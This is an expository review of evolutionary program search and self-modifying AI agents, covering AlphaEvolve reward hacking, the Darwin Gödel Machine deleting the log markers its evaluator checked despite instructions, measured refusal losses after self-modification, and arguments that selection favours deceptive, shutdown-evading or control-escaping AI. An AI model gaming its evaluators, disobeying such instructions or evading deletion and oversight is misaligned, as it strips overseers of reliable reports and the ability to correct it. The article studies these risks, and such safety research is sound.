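*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate problems that Google DeepMind researchers had when they used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes. These probes are safeguards for Gemini, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to look for requests for help with cyberattacks.

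AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from a standard one. The best designs improved less on the test data than their search scores suggested. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early gain came from chance, because the same design produces better or worse probes depending on the random values training starts from. This is another case of the winner's curse, which they reduced by training each design several times. They also advise tracking measurements that the search does not optimise.

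The search still produced a useful probe. Its weighted error on the test data was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the standard design and 2.50% for the best probe that the researchers designed by hand. The separate test results also show where the evolved probe was worse:

| Share of attacks missed | Standard probe | Early evolved probe | Final evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts | 88% | 8% | 5% |
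| Known jailbreaks | 2% | 42% | 11% |

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards. The search score didn't include performance on jailbreaks, so selection didn't favor evolved probes that kept the standard probe's strength against them. Part of the loss may come from where the researchers set each probe's alarm threshold. A single average would have hidden the loss, because the evolved probes were better overall.

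The reward hacking occurred in a different search, in which AlphaEvolve evolved prompts to attack the model. Some prompts became so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack. Kramár and colleagues changed the evaluator to count missing responses as failures. They write that such surprises were common and recommend starting with a short search, comparing its results with held-out measurements and fixing the evaluator before running a longer search.

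### Checking the task before the search

In a study by Bäuerle and colleagues, eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and published several papers on what they found. Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

Closing a loophole sometimes removes a useful signal. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a geometric figure with as few planes as possible. Counting only the planes in complete solutions gave the search no sign of partial progress. The mathematician suggested giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. The AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could try incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. If the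 penalty is too low, selection will prefer an incomplete answer.

Google DeepMind added a critique agent, a language model that reads the proposed experiment and looks for known kinds of loophole. Users could also run the starting program in a short test and inspect pictures of its output before starting a search lasting several days. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent caught common problems, but exploits still often emerged during the search. They did not measure how many exploits the agent prevented, and they describe the evidence for their tools as limited.

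A critique before the search can find only flaws that a person or model has predicted. The search then tries thousands of programs, any of which may exploit a flaw that the critique missed. Participants therefore monitored their experiments, inspected the mathematical objects that the programs produced, and restarted with a stricter score when something was wrong.

### A second agent as inspector

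Vesper, the system Ishibashi and colleagues built, adds an inspection to every pass through the loop. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If the agent finds an exploit, Vesper keeps the program out of the parent pool so that it leaves no descendants, which matters more than removing it from the final results.

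Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The score was the sum of the circles' radii. The human record was 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. They ran each setting twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per search.

| Model writing the programs | Access to the history of past attempts | Programs per run | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
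| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% |

Without the inspector, the stronger model's searches recorded scores above 10 billion. Such a score is impossible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

The evaluator could have rejected any higher score with one line of code. No impossible score reached the parent pool when the inspector was used, so it evidently caught the most extreme exploits.

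The inspector was the weaker of the two models, and nobody measured how many subtler exploits it missed or how many honest programs it flagged. Missing one exploit is enough for selection to fail if that exploit scores higher than any honest program can. In the first setting, the inspector flagged an average of 26 programs per run. If those were 95% of the exploits, and each exploit had the same independent chance of getting through, at least one would have passed in about three runs out of four. The inspector would have to catch 99.8% of exploits to keep that risk below 5%.

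The inspections did not lead to better packings. Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspections improved the stronger model's search, but their results show the same best valid score, 2.63599, with and without the inspector when the model had no access to past attempts. With access, the score was 2.63110 with the inspector and 2.63599 without it. Inspections also used part of the budget, which left room for 338 programs instead of 452 when the model had no access. Exploits may have done little damage here because the stronger model could match the human record after using only a tenth of its tokens. A harder problem would leave more time for exploits to displace valid programs.

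Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but two models on one task are weak evidence for a general rule. The weaker model's 0% does not depend entirely on the inspector's judgement, though, because its searches contained no impossible scores even without the inspector. Poudel and colleagues instead recommend stronger models, because they expect a model that reasons more carefully to respect an off-limits marker that the software does not enforce, but they did not test this. A stronger model may make fewer careless deletions and still write more deliberate exploits, and enforcing the rule in the software prevents both.

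### How much selection contributes

The impressive results of these systems could come mainly from selection or mainly from the language model. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared running one longer search, in which selection passes improvements from program to program, with running many separate searches and keeping the best result, using the same total number of attempts for each approach.

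The best balance between the number of searches and the steps in each varied widely. With a tenth of the full budget, one system did best on the server task with four searches of 196 steps, while another did best with 36 searches of 22 steps. With the full budget, the first system gained nothing on that task after 60 steps. When extra steps stop helping but extra searches still help, selection within a search adds little further improvement, and the results depend more on a lucky start.

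Some of these patterns came from faults in the evaluators. A system called AdaEvolve reached its highest score on transaction scheduling after only 40 steps, but its top program was the one that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions. A longer search could hardly improve on that score. A researcher running one or two searches would probably have missed the exploit, since only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with it. Running more searches raises both the chance of finding a good program and the chance that an exploit scores highest.

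This study could not measure how much selection contributed, because every search used it. In their later paper, Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone and the researcher keeps the best. Earlier comparisons usually gave both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes the parent and other earlier programs, so each evolutionary attempt used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. The table shows evolution's lead when both methods used the same number of tokens, after the researchers removed the exploits they found.

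| Model | Task | Evolution's lead over sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Heilbronn problem | 23 to 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | The other four tasks | −1 to 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heilbronn problem | 17 to 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Circle packing | 1 to 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Data transfers | 53 to 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transaction scheduling | 15 to 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Server task | 6 to 15% |

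Selection added little on most tasks with GPT-5-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 30% on average from evolution. Oved and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of evolution largely vanishes is therefore too general. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out. By then, independent sampling had almost stopped improving, while the evolutionary searches were still getting better.

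Percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is. In circle packing, AlphaEvolve beat the human record by less than 0.1%. If evolution leads sampling by 4%, sampling reaches about 2.53 when evolution reaches 2.636, which leaves sampling well short of the previous human record. Not all of the lead is due to selection, though. Evolutionary prompts also show the model its earlier work, which could help even if the system chose parents at random.

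The first policies that Poudel and colleagues evolved scored in the 70s and 80s on the long-text tasks. The researchers then studied why the search had stalled, chose new measurements from published work and wrote a new starting program. This program scored about 91.2 before any evolution, and the search that followed added about 0.2 points. In that project, most of the final quality came from people deciding what the search should vary.

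Independent sampling still depends on the evaluator, because it selects the sample with the highest score. But a sampled exploit has no descendants, so a researcher who finds it can delete it without affecting the other samples. In three of the evolutionary searches for transaction schedules, by contrast, the exploit had filled all the top places in the archive, and Oved and colleagues had to exclude those runs from the corrected comparison.

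## Software that modifies itself: whether safety properties survive repeated selection

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that changes its own code, prompts, memory, tools or weights and keeps some of the changes. Unlike the programs that AlphaEvolve evolves, it writes its own edits, so a change it keeps can affect how it makes and judges later ones. Suppose such an agent starts out refusing to write malicious code, then keeps whatever changes raise its programming score. Its refusals don't affect that score, so selection does nothing to preserve them.

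The problem predates language models. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) quotes a 1983 account by Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One new rule soon earned nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add, he finally put a small part of the code out of their reach.

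### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argued in the same essay that evolution is an unsafe way to build a self-improving AI. In his example, the makers of an AI copy it many times, mutate the copies blindly and keep the ones that play the best chess. He expected this process to replace the AI's general abilities with ones that work only for chess. A mutation that destroyed an ability the tests didn't require would count as a gain in efficiency.

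The AI's goals would become simpler in the same way. An AI whose goal is to help people, and which plays chess because it believes winning helps them, plays no better than one whose only goal is to win, so random mutation would eventually leave only the goal of winning.

In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky made the point about evolved code in general. Such code does what its makers ask, most of the time and under the circumstances they tested, but it may also do something else on the side. He envisaged a safe AI that would redesign itself over many cycles, and he concluded that the process must preserve its goals precisely. The argument has four premises:

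1. Selection protects only the properties that affect the score.
2. A self-improving AI makes a very large number of changes to itself.
3. Each change carries its own small risk of damaging the AI's goals.
4. Such damage is permanent and can be disastrous.

If each of n changes has an independent chance p of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a million changes with a one-in-a-million risk each, that is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

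| Changes | Risk of 1 in 10,000 each | Risk of 1 in a million each | Risk of 1 in 100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8% | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 63% | 1% |

Ordinary testing cannot establish that a risk is below one in 100 million, because showing this with 95% confidence would require an AI to pass about 300 million independent tests without a failure.

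### Whether the premises hold

Earlier experiments strongly support the premise that selection protects only the properties that are tested or scored. GenProg, an automated bug-repair program, deleted features that no test used except the one exposing the bug. The evolved probes for Gemini became worse at catching jailbreaks, which was not part of the search score.

Yudkowsky thought safe evolution was still possible. A property can survive if the tests select for it in a wide enough range of situations, although he doubted that any tests could be as varied as the real world. He also suggested that the AIs could screen mutations themselves, first using a tenth of their computing capacity and then using all of it. If the weaker check ever missed a harmful mutation that the stronger one caught, the makers would abandon the method. He expected about a thousand harmful mutations to get past the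 weaker check alone before one got past both, so the makers would have plenty of warning.

That warning depends on the two checks having different weaknesses. If both define damage the same way, a harmful mutation that the definition misses will pass both. Yudkowsky described the dangerous case as an undetected mutation that helps its carrier reproduce, which selection would then multiply. Still, he wrote that a project with these precautions and a protected goal system "would probably work out okay", though he preferred an AI that redesigned itself deliberately.

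Experiments so far have involved few changes. The longest run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, made 150, but an agent that made one change a minute would reach a million in less than two years. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. They find that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

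The 63% figure also assumes that errors are independent, and a shared cause can make the total risk much lower. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's safety checks have a blind spot. If they do, each change has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing disaster, and otherwise there is no risk. The average risk per change is still one in a million, but the chance of disaster over a million changes is only 1%.

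Errors can also make later errors more likely. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster directly and a one-in-100,000 chance of disabling the agent's checks. Once the checks fail, the risk of disaster rises to one in 1,000 per change. Over 10,000 changes, the total risk is about 9.5%, compared with 1% if the checks cannot fail. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one disaster never exceeds the sum of the risks of the individual changes. A million changes with a true risk of one in 100 million each therefore carry a total risk of at most 1%.

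The demand for exact preservation depends mostly on the assumption that damage is permanent. If people can notice damage and restore an earlier version, they can tolerate some errors. Suppose one change in 1,000 damages the agent's goals, but monitoring catches and reverses 99.9% of these cases before they cause harm. Each change then has a one-in-a-million chance of causing damage that isn't reversed in time.

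Restoring an earlier version works only while the agent cannot prevent it. Yudkowsky expected a mature AI with damaged goals to pretend to be friendly and hide the change until it was powerful enough to act. He proposed a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof record of every input from which people could reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment. To keep a plan secret, the AI would then have to defeat every current and future analysis tool. He thought only very well-funded projects could afford such a recorder.

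Requiring exact preservation seems unnecessarily strict when an agent runs in a sealed test environment and its makers keep every version. The case for requiring it is much stronger when the agent acts in the world and can resist correction.

### Harris's tree of programs

Yudkowsky's argument concerns properties that the score leaves out. Harris asks the more basic question of whether selection among AIs that design their successors reliably improves even the score. In his model, the possible programs form an infinite tree. Each program designs its successors, which may have little in common with it, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. People don't control the designs, but the model assumes that they decide how much computing power each program gets for producing successors, an amount Harris calls the program's fitness. That assumption would fail for AI systems that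 reproduce outside human control.

If program m has fitness fₘ and designs program n with probability Qₙₘ, the amount of n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. Nothing in this equation makes fitness rise. If every program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself, the whole population gets worse, because selection has no better program to choose.

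A program's long-run success depends on its descendants more than on its own fitness, as in survival of the flattest. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a line of descent grows per generation in the long run. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1.5 and passes it on unchanged. After ten generations, the first program's line has tripled and the second's has grown 58-fold.

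Harris's main theorem shows that selection makes a population's average fitness converge to f*, the highest level its designs can reach or approach, if two conditions hold. First, f* must be finite. Second, every program must have at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further identical copies. Harris calls this second condition η-locking.

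For example, suppose the maximum fitness f* is 2 and at least a tenth of any unlocked program's successors are locked copies (η = 0.1). The unlocked population can then grow by a factor of at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per generation. Once the search has found a program with a fitness of 1.9, its locked copies grow by a factor of 1.9. They gain at least 5.6% per generation on the unlocked programs and outgrow all less fit locked ones. The same reasoning applies to programs with fitness ever closer to 2, so nearly the whole population eventually has a fitness close to the maximum.

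Locked copies resemble the separate slot in which Rudolph's algorithm records its best string, except that they compete for resources. Their drawback is that almost every program eventually belongs to a line that has stopped improving itself. The theorem also puts no limit on how long this takes. It treats the population as infinitely divisible, so no program disappears by chance. In a population of 100 agents, the first locked copy of an excellent program could easily die out before it spread.

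The guarantee is much weaker if either condition fails. Harris also considers programs that have a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as themselves, but no locked copies. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η × f*, which is only 0.2 in this example, and average fitness may go up and down forever. If fitness has no upper limit, each new program may be so much fitter than the last that it outnumbers all earlier locked copies, and most of its own successors may still be useless.

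High fitness also doesn't ensure that people benefit. Harris proves that the expected benefit converges to the level typical of the fittest programs if benefit varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit. A rare catastrophe can violate the second condition. Suppose one program in a billion does a trillion units of harm and every other program does one unit of good. The average benefit is then −999 units per program.

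Selection can also favor programs that deceive their evaluators. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Under η-locking with limited fitness, selection then drives both to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 3, average fitness converges to 13. Honest programs with the same capability have a fitness of 10, so the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows nearly fourteenfold in ten generations.

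That result assumes that deception goes unpunished. If people often catch deceptive programs and cut their computing power, selection works against deception, though it still favours any kind that people fail to catch. Harris suggests relying on automatic tests, since a program gains nothing from deceiving people who don't judge it. He acknowledges that the program could still exploit flaws in the tests.

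### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a self-modifying coding agent that was evaluated only by an automatic test. The starting agent could run commands and edit files, and it solved 20% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it was tested on.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. The resulting agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and then another 140 if it scores above 40% and ranks among the top two. It joins the archive as long as it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

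After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems. It had a more precise editing tool, made several attempts at each problem, and used a language model to choose among them. It also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a multi-language programming test that the search had not used, while the starting agent solved 14.2%. The improvement therefore did not come only from exploiting one test.

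Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so mutations that were harmful by this measure played a part in producing it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, the system made less progress, because a bad change made later improvements harder.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from hallucinating tool use. With very long inputs, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run anything. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the model copied those markers into its own text, the evaluator counted an invented tool call. The score ran from 0 to 2.

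One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers the evaluator looked for, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the evaluator found no hallucinations, although the underlying problem remained.

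The researchers had hidden the evaluator's checking code from the agent because they had found that such cheating was more common when the agent could see that code. But the agent could still edit the code that produced the evaluator's evidence. Protecting code as Lenat did would have prevented this only if the protection had also covered the code that wrote the markers.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments, reviewed the changes to their code, and reported no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. But the main experiment measured only programming ability, so it doesn't show whether the agents kept other properties, such as refusing malicious requests.

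The agents had no control over the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descent will be. This idea is close to Harris's lineage exponent.

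### Measured losses of safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. The researchers use "evolution" for any lasting self-modification, even just remembering what worked. The table gives results for two coding agents that they asked to write malicious code before and after self-modification.

| What the agent changed | Response to malicious requests | Before | After |
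|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over three rounds of coding tasks | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory, over three rounds of coding tasks | Carried out the attack | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of search | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of search | Carried out the attack | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The workflow experiment is the closest to evolutionary computing, because the system scored many workflows on ordinary programming problems and kept the best. The winning workflow looked harmless. It wrote three independent answers, then combined them or picked the best. If each answer were a refusal 36.3% of the time, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, which is close to the measured refusal rate of 5.6%. The combining step also tended to choose more detailed answers, such as a fully working attack over a simulation of one. A single useful change can therefore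 explain most of the lost refusals, without any gradual decay.

In another experiment, a customer-service agent stored customers' ratings of its earlier actions. It stayed safe for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The researchers tested only ten requests at each checkpoint, but their logs support this explanation.

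Safety declined more gradually in models that trained on data they had generated themselves. Shao and colleagues trained two such models for 200 steps and tested them every ten, and the share of safe answers drifted downwards. Additional safety training raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

They also gave agents two similar tasks in a row, so that a tool written for the first might cause a security problem in the second. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives into a folder, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite a system file. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and the worst model did so in 76%. Some of these failures may be ordinary insecure programming, since an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistake.

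When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate recovered somewhat, from 54.4% to 66.9%.

### SEABench and the question of cause

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) criticises this earlier work for comparing average safety before and after self-modification without showing what caused the failures. In the memory experiment, the modified agent had a prompt full of coding advice that the original lacked. Similar advice from a human programmer might have reduced refusals just as much.

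Das and colleagues therefore paired each self-modifying agent with an otherwise identical one that could not change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. While working through ordinary tasks, the self-modifying agent could rewrite its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools, depending on the trial. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely.

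| Tests included | Failures, self-modifying agents | Failures, unchanged agents |
|---|---|---|
| The 720 final tests | 316 (44%) | 0 |
| All 3,435 tests tried while searching for the final ones | 1,105 (32%) | 833 (24%) |

The unchanged agent has zero failures in the first row because Das and colleagues began with tests it passed, then revised them to find cases where only the self-modifying agent failed. In the wider count, which is more informative, self-modification increased failures by about a third, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Both agents failed in 591 cases, so more than half of the self-modifying agent's failures also occurred without self-modification. Even the wider count comes from a search for failures, so it does not measure how often they would occur in everyday use.

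Self-modification also made the agents more useful, raising the share of final tasks they completed from 36% to 47%. Changes to tools were the most dangerous, with failures in 56% of final tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when hiding them should have been the default. Such a change can make a tool more convenient in one task but expose private information in another.

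A monitor that read the agent's written reasoning stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs by one model and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by tools. An agent can reason safely and then call a tool that contains the fault.

Das and colleagues attribute failures to the self-modification process as a whole. To prove that one change caused a failure, they would need to compare two agents that differed only in that change, and they leave this for later research.

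### Small losses that compound

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, warn that losses too small to notice can add up. If safety falls by 1% per generation, they write, the total loss after 50 generations is 40%. The arithmetic is correct, since

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

However, Lin and colleagues calculated this figure rather than measuring it in an agent. They assumed that every generation loses the same fraction of what remains and that no later change restores any of what was lost.

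If each generation were equally likely to gain or lose 1%, the typical net change after 50 generations would be only about 7%. Steady losses are more plausible for an agent that starts out very safe, because one that already refuses 99% of malicious requests has little room to improve. Similarly, most random bit flips harm a nearly perfect OneMax string.

The coding agent in the memory experiment lost an average of 18% of its remaining refusals per round, and the customer-service agent lost most of its safety after a single incident, so neither followed a steady 1% decline. At its average rate of loss, the coding agent would refuse practically nothing after 50 rounds, but nobody has tested whether the decline continues.

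A 1% loss is hard to detect when the makers compare each agent only with its parent. If the parent refuses 90% of malicious requests and the child refuses 89.1%, the makers need about 20,000 test requests per agent to reduce the noise to a third of that gap. The same limit applies to the statistical acceptance rules for noisy scores. But after 50 such losses the rate falls to 54%, and the makers need only 50 requests per agent to detect the difference from the original.

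The makers can therefore limit this kind of drift by keeping the original agent and comparing every new version with it. Allowing each version to lose 1% relative to its parent permits a total loss of 40% in 50 generations, whereas measuring the 1% from the original limits the total loss to 1%, apart from measurement error. Ofria did something similar when he removed programs that copied themselves faster than their ancestors. The comparison protects only the properties that the makers test, and it comes too late if a single generation can do irreversible harm.

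### Accepting only changes with a proof

One reply to Yudkowsky's argument is to accept a change only after proving it safe. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program called the Gödel machine. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* explains, the machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. A rewrite that harmed those goals would fail this test, provided the utility measure described them correctly.

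Nobody has built a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would modify itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove this for most changes to an AI system, so they replaced the proofs with tests. Whether an extra tool helps a coding agent, for instance, depends on how the agent's language model responds, and the tool may confuse the model even if it seems certain to help.

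A less demanding rule requires only a proof that the change preserves a particular safety property. Testing can then show whether the change is useful. Programmers have proved such properties for ordinary software, though with great effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

These guarantees can be very specific. For example, a proof might establish that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing selected inputs could not give that assurance. But the proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program can avoid every memory error and still compute the wrong answer.

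The tools in Shao and colleagues' experiments show where such proofs could help a self-modifying agent and where they could not. A proof that the tool for unpacking archives never writes outside the chosen folder, whatever the archive contains, would block the attack. Another agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. The agent later used it on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. A proof that the tool removed everything on its list would have succeeded without exposing this problem, because the list omitted ages and postal codes.

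If every accepted version of a program has a valid proof of the same safety property, the millionth version has that property as surely as the first. The remaining risk comes from errors that all the proofs share, such as a faulty checker or a property that leaves something out. A long search can still find these errors, just as it can find a flaw in an evaluator.

The agent must also be unable to edit the checker or the statement of the property. Otherwise it might weaken them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers. Requiring a proof that a new checker is reliable does not fully solve this problem. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An agent therefore cannot use its present checker to prove that an equally strong replacement is free of contradictions, so people need some other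 reason to trust the replacement.

For agents built on language models, the largest gap in what proofs can cover is the model itself. A proof could guarantee that the Darwin Gödel Machine's code always writes its markers to the log or never touches the evaluator's files, but not that a new prompt or memory leaves the agent as likely to refuse a malicious request, because refusals depend on how a network with billions of weights responds to open-ended text. Nobody has a definition of "malicious request" precise enough for a proof, so developers still have to test refusals on examples.

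## Selection by people and selection by the environment

Developers can test an agent's refusals and discard the versions that fail, but only while they decide which versions to copy. If agents copy themselves from server to server and nobody chooses among them, selection depends only on how many copies each version leaves. An agent that ignores a shutdown command can keep copying itself after one that obeys has stopped, so selection favors disobedience even though it is harmful by the developers' standards.

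GenProg's deletions also raised the score while working against the researchers' purpose, but the researchers could write better tests. When the environment does the selecting, there is no written fitness function to add tests to. People can still change the environment, for instance by deleting agents wherever they find them, but then the agents that are hardest to find leave the most copies.

Tom Ray built a small world of this kind, called Tierra, more than 30 years ago. Self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set them no goal. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how parasites soon evolved that skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites.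 In Avida, by contrast, each program has its own protected memory, and people choose what to reward.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the race to build AI already meets the conditions for natural selection. The argument, which Boudry and Friederich restate in *The Selfish Machine?*, has four main premises:

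1. AI systems vary, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. These are the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970.
2. Competition between companies and between states leads them to hand more decisions to AI and to adopt whichever agents are most effective.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish traits. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as helping relatives or trading favours, and these are unlikely to exist between people and AI systems far more capable than they are.
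4. AI systems copy themselves and change much faster than organisms do, so such traits could develop very quickly.

Hendrycks concludes that the agents that win this competition will tend to be deceptive and seek power, and that people will lose control to them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. The AI doesn't need a selfish motive. An AI that helps people build more intelligent systems counts as selfish if those systems are harder to interpret, because people then have less control over what goes on inside them.

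Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks's paper consisted of verbal arguments and reached an extreme conclusion without using any of the many formal models of selection from biology and economics. A formal model is most needed for the third premise, because selection has also produced animals that serve people, such as sheepdogs.

### Breeders and ecosystems

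The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take account of this difficulty in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels expect selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario to lead reliably to cheating, parasitism and deception, as it did in Tierra.

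AI can evolve once systems can make copies that differ, pass the differences on, and spread more or less widely because of them. Parts of this process already exist. Developers fine-tune models, attach small sets of extra weights called adapters, and merge models, and later versions can inherit all these changes. According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper identifies two thresholds that AI has not crossed, because people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

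Neither threshold requires human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. AI could also evolve faster than any virus, because it can write what it learns into its next copy. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another shortcut from the paper, in which a language model might work out what function it needs to survive and then find code that provides it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

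### Escape from imperfect control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that attempts to control reproduction can backfire. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, such attempts will, "unless control is perfect", select most strongly for traits that enable escape. They compare this to antibiotic resistance. Ofria's Avida experiment is a closer match, because his filter for fast copying selected programs that evaded it.

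Suppose that each agent makes 50 copies and that defenders delete 99% of them. An ordinary agent then leaves an average of 0.5 surviving copies. A variant that defenders catch only 97% of the time leaves 1.5, three times as many. The variant would have no advantage without the defenders, so their deletions create the selection for evasion.

The defence still helps because it also limits the number of copies, and so the number of chances for evasion to arise. The table starts with 1,000 ordinary agents and assumes that one surviving copy in a million has a change that lets it evade the defence.

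| Surviving copies per agent | Total surviving copies before the agents die out | Chance that an evasive variant appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | 9% |
| 1.1 | no limit | practically certain |

Imperfect control can therefore still work if it keeps the average number of surviving copies per agent well below one and if evasive changes are rare. Random copying errors might produce such changes rarely enough. But an agent that can search for the code it needs would find a way to evade control much more often than once in a million copies, which makes the warning more serious for AI than for bacteria.

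According to the institute's statement, the three authors want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over reproduction. Their measures include human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself, a record of where adapters and merged models come from, and routine tests that penalize deception.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already rejected Hendrycks's argument in 2025. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies inherit their parents' temperament, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Owners usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, and most breeds are friendly as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that natural selection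 acts on AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

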